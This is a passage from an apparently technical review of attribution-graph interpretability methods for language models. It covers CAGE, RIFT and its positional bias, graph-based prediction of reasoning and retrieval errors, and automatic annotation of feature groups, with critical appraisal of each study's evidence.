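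*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method called CAGE. The nodes of its graph are tokens or sentences rather than features. The edges can come from any method that scores inputs, such as removing a sentence and measuring how much less likely the output becomes. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, then rescales the rest so that the edges into each generated token add up to 1.

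Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the model generates three more:

| Generated token | Share from $P_1$ | From $P_2$ | From $G_1$ | From $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | none | none |
| $G_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | none |
| $G_3$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A direct explanation of $G_3$ gives all of the prompt's credit to $P_2$. CAGE divides each generated token's share among the prompt tokens that influenced it. $P_1$ accounts for 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 of $G_2$, and therefore for 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.53 of $G_3$. $P_2$ accounts for the other 0.47.

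For a whole text, the calculation is the same sum over paths used for influence in a feature graph. The paper also gives a formula for a single token, which includes only paths with at most one generated token in between. That formula would give $P_1$ only 0.29 here, because it omits the path through both $G_1$ and $G_2$.

Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE improves attribution coverage by an average of 40% over direct scores. To measure coverage, they added unrelated sentences to math problems and checked how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, and its highest score was 0.635.

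A method that ignores the model can get a perfect score on this measure. For example, if a prompt has three relevant sentences and two unrelated ones, dividing credit equally gives each sentence 20%. This is within the accepted range of 16.7% to 50% for relevant sentences, so the coverage is 1. CAGE may therefore score better partly because it spreads credit more evenly.

The second test is more convincing. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons, across four models and three datasets. Average gains ranged from 11% to 16%, but some gains were tiny, such as an area under the curve of 0.184 instead of 0.185. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods, which fit a simple model to the effects of removing parts of the prompt.

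Walker and Ewetz also tested the decision to discard signs. For sentence-removal scores on Qwen3 8B, the area under the curve was 0.241 for direct scores and 0.186 for CAGE, where lower is better. Removing CAGE's rescaling raised its area to 0.212, and also restoring the negative scores raised it to 0.214. The rescaling therefore helped, but without it, keeping the signs made almost no difference. They did not try a version that keeps the signs and rescales the scores in some stable way.

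### When adding up paths measures position

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, compared token scores with what happened when they replaced the tokens. Their own score, also called RIFT, uses only the best path from a token to the final position. It treats each edge as an electrical resistor with resistance $1/c$, adds the resistances along a path $P$, and takes the path with the lowest total:

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_P \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}.$$

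A single weak edge makes a path's resistance large. An edge with a weight of 0.01, for example, adds 100.

Suppose one token reaches the final position by a single two-edge path with weights of 0.1, and another by five separate two-edge paths with weights of 0.08. The scores disagree about which matters more:

| Score | One path, weights of 0.1 | Five paths, weights of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.01 | 0.032 |
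| Attention flow | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RIFT | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The experiment used three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 3B, with 576 held-out prompts. In 448 of them, the model had to look up a value in an artificial list of records such as "river: M". The other 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, Jin and colleagues picked 12 tokens and replaced them one at a time with random tokens of the same kind. They did this twice per token, averaged the size of the effect on the answer, and correlated the averages with each score.

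| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Follow two records | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

These are mean Spearman correlations. The token-distance score ranks nearer tokens higher. Jin and colleagues chose the baselines and the rule for success in advance. RIFT beat all three baselines on each of nine datasets, by 0.23 to 0.88. Even a perfect method would have scored below 1, because the results of two random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71.

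The baselines did badly because they mostly reflected how early a token came, while the measured effect of replacing a token was almost unrelated to its position. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens in exact order from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. Early tokens have far more paths to the final position because information can pass through any of the tokens in between. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 paths from the previous token and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back. Jin and colleagues prove that if all edges had equal weight, rollout and attention flow would grow with distance while RIFT would stay the same.

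RIFT's lead over other simple scores was much smaller. Scoring each token by the strongest attention weight it received from the final position, in any layer, did only 0.03 to 0.20 worse than RIFT. The best path from the token that held the answer was almost always a single jump to the final position, so these tasks hardly tested whether RIFT can follow several steps. The prompts were also short (at most 307 tokens), and every answer was a single token.

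Influence in a feature graph also sums over all paths, and a feature on an early token can reach the output through features on every later token. Feature graphs could therefore have the same bias, but Jin and colleagues tested only token graphs. The bias may be weaker in feature graphs because their edges depend on what information the attention heads move and which inputs each feature responds to, so a target may get most of its input from a few sources.

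In a pilot experiment on a four-layer model, Jin and colleagues measured effective resistance, which combines all paths as if they were parallel wires. It correlated strongly with position when the edges came from attention (−0.89), but only weakly when they came from the model's local derivatives (−0.16). In full-size models, it followed position in both cases. They propose that this bias depends on how widely each token spreads its weight, and that additional layers then multiply the number of paths.

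Influence predicted ablation effects better than direct edges did in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, but it could still be biased towards early tokens. Researchers could check for this bias by ranking features at the same token position by influence and by their strongest single path, then comparing both rankings with ablation effects. CAGE avoids this bias for prompt tokens because its edges lead only into generated tokens, so every prompt token has the same number of possible paths to the answer.

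### Predicting errors from a graph's shape

If a model computes wrong answers differently from right ones, its attribution graphs might reveal errors without anyone reading them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on reasoning steps written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built a feature graph for the last token of each step and summarized it in numbers, including how many features were active, how strong and influential they were, and how densely the graph was connected. They then trained a standard classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

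They compared the classifier with ten baselines, including measures of the model's uncertainty and probes trained on its internal vectors. The table gives AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best baseline | Graph classifier | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
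|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8 or 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1 or 69.6 | 90.5 |
| Math word problems | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 or 57.0 | 70.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the baselines missed, but most of it is specific to the task. A classifier trained on one task and tested on another usually did worse than the best baseline, and sometimes worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks brought the scores for arithmetic and word problems back up, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has seen examples of each.

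A classifier with an AUROC of 92.5 can also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, this one has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 of them and raise about 366 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study failures.

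The shape of the graph contributed least. For arithmetic, leaving out measures of connections and paths lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out measures of feature strength and influence lowered it to 88.3. Some of the useful numbers, such as the count of active features and the uncertainty of the output, can be computed without edges. A classifier given only those numbers would be a better baseline for deciding whether the graph is worth building.

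Zhao and colleagues also corrected two errors by changing single features. In one, the model multiplied by 7 too early when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Turning off a multiplication feature led it to add first and reach the correct answer, 147. The feature therefore contributed to that mistake, but two successes don't show how often such repairs work.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, used graphs to study models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such models can get an answer wrong even when the documents contain it. For each of three question sets, Guo and colleagues took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, calculated edges between features, and combined the edges into graphs of tokens. The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single node.

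A neural network trained on half of these graphs predicted which of the remaining answers were correct. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than with the only baseline, which was to prompt the model to classify its own answer as right or wrong. The 11.53% may be a relative gain rather than percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement.

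The comparison was also uneven, because the network was trained on hundreds of labeled answers while the baseline used none. Fairer baselines would have been a probe trained on the same labels and a classifier based on answer length, since a longer chain of reasoning produces a bigger graph and may also be more or less likely to be right. Guo and colleagues split each question set separately and did not test whether a detector trained on one set works on another.

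In a set of 667 questions with both helpful and distracting documents, wrong answers drew more heavily on the documents early on and less on the question. Guo and colleagues therefore increased attention within the question and reduced early attention to the documents, which raised accuracy to 61.6%. The gain is about 34 questions, measured on the same set that had suggested the change. New questions would be a stricter test, and rescaling attention between randomly chosen groups of tokens would show how much of the gain depends on the pattern found in wrong answers.

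### Turning graphs into words

Even a pruned graph has too many features to describe one by one, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" and "say a capital" in the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues report that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, for this work. The model first describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. Annotating a graph with about 80 features costs a few cents, and one with about 585 costs around 60 cents.

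Patel and colleagues compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B. A language model summarized the descriptions of the features in each group. In the feature detection test, a model had to use the summary to pick, from ten features, the one that belonged to the group. In the text detection test, it had to pick, from ten passages, the five that activated features in the group.

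| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | not applicable |

The automatic groups are far better than random ones, but the table doesn't show that they are better than human ones. The automatic method forms its groups from the same kind of written descriptions that the feature detection test uses, which gives it an advantage on that test. Human annotators also consider where a feature is active and what it connects to. On text detection, which uses the passages themselves, the top-50 version and the human annotators tied.

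The method also found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions, such as "Texas" in a question about Dallas. In two of the other three graphs it missed relevant features, and the third had none. However, the annotating model is given the question and could surely infer "Texas" from that alone, so it may label a vague feature "Texas" even though its instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions. Giving it the features from one question and the text of another would show how much the question helps.

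A readable name doesn't establish a group's causal role, because the name summarizes what activates the features across many texts, while their role in a graph depends on what they do on one prompt. For example, two features that respond to Texas can push the answer in opposite directions, and a person who sees only the name would not notice. The method of Patel and colleagues also ignores layers, token positions and the edges between features. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the calculation.

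Patel and colleagues steered the groups they found for the intermediate step. Doubling the groups' activations made the correct answer more likely, and turning them off made it less likely. This supports the labels, although other equally influential groups might have had similar effects.

Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared their feature groups with such alternatives in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a later version of the probe-prompting study mentioned earlier. Their method measures each feature's activity on four or five new prompts about the same concepts and uses fixed rules to decide its role. A feature that is always most active on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, while one that is active on words like "is" just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" group. For the Dallas question, the method put 458 features into eight groups, while the human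 annotation had 21 features in five.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one state for another. They suppressed the features for the original state and its city and capital, amplified those for a different state, and checked whether the model named the new capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 state pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used top-ranked features with the same total influence. When Dallas was the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of the 49 other states and the human ones for 38.

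These are large margins over good baselines, but they depend on a favorable setting. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for the best strength, while for the influence-ranked baseline they searched only for the best strength. Success also fell to 41.7% for questions about company founders and 18.9% for questions about painters, compared with 7.6% and 1.1% for random features.

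In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, so a drop in the original answer was poor evidence for the labels. The useful evidence was that the model gave a particular new answer. Even that can be weak evidence if the intervention amplifies "say Austin" features, because they promote "Austin" directly, regardless of how the model normally finds a capital.

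Labels that take little effort to produce are already useful for deciding what to test. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups of features about rivers, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. But the features might be active simply because "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the next step would be to suppress them and see whether the model still writes about a river.
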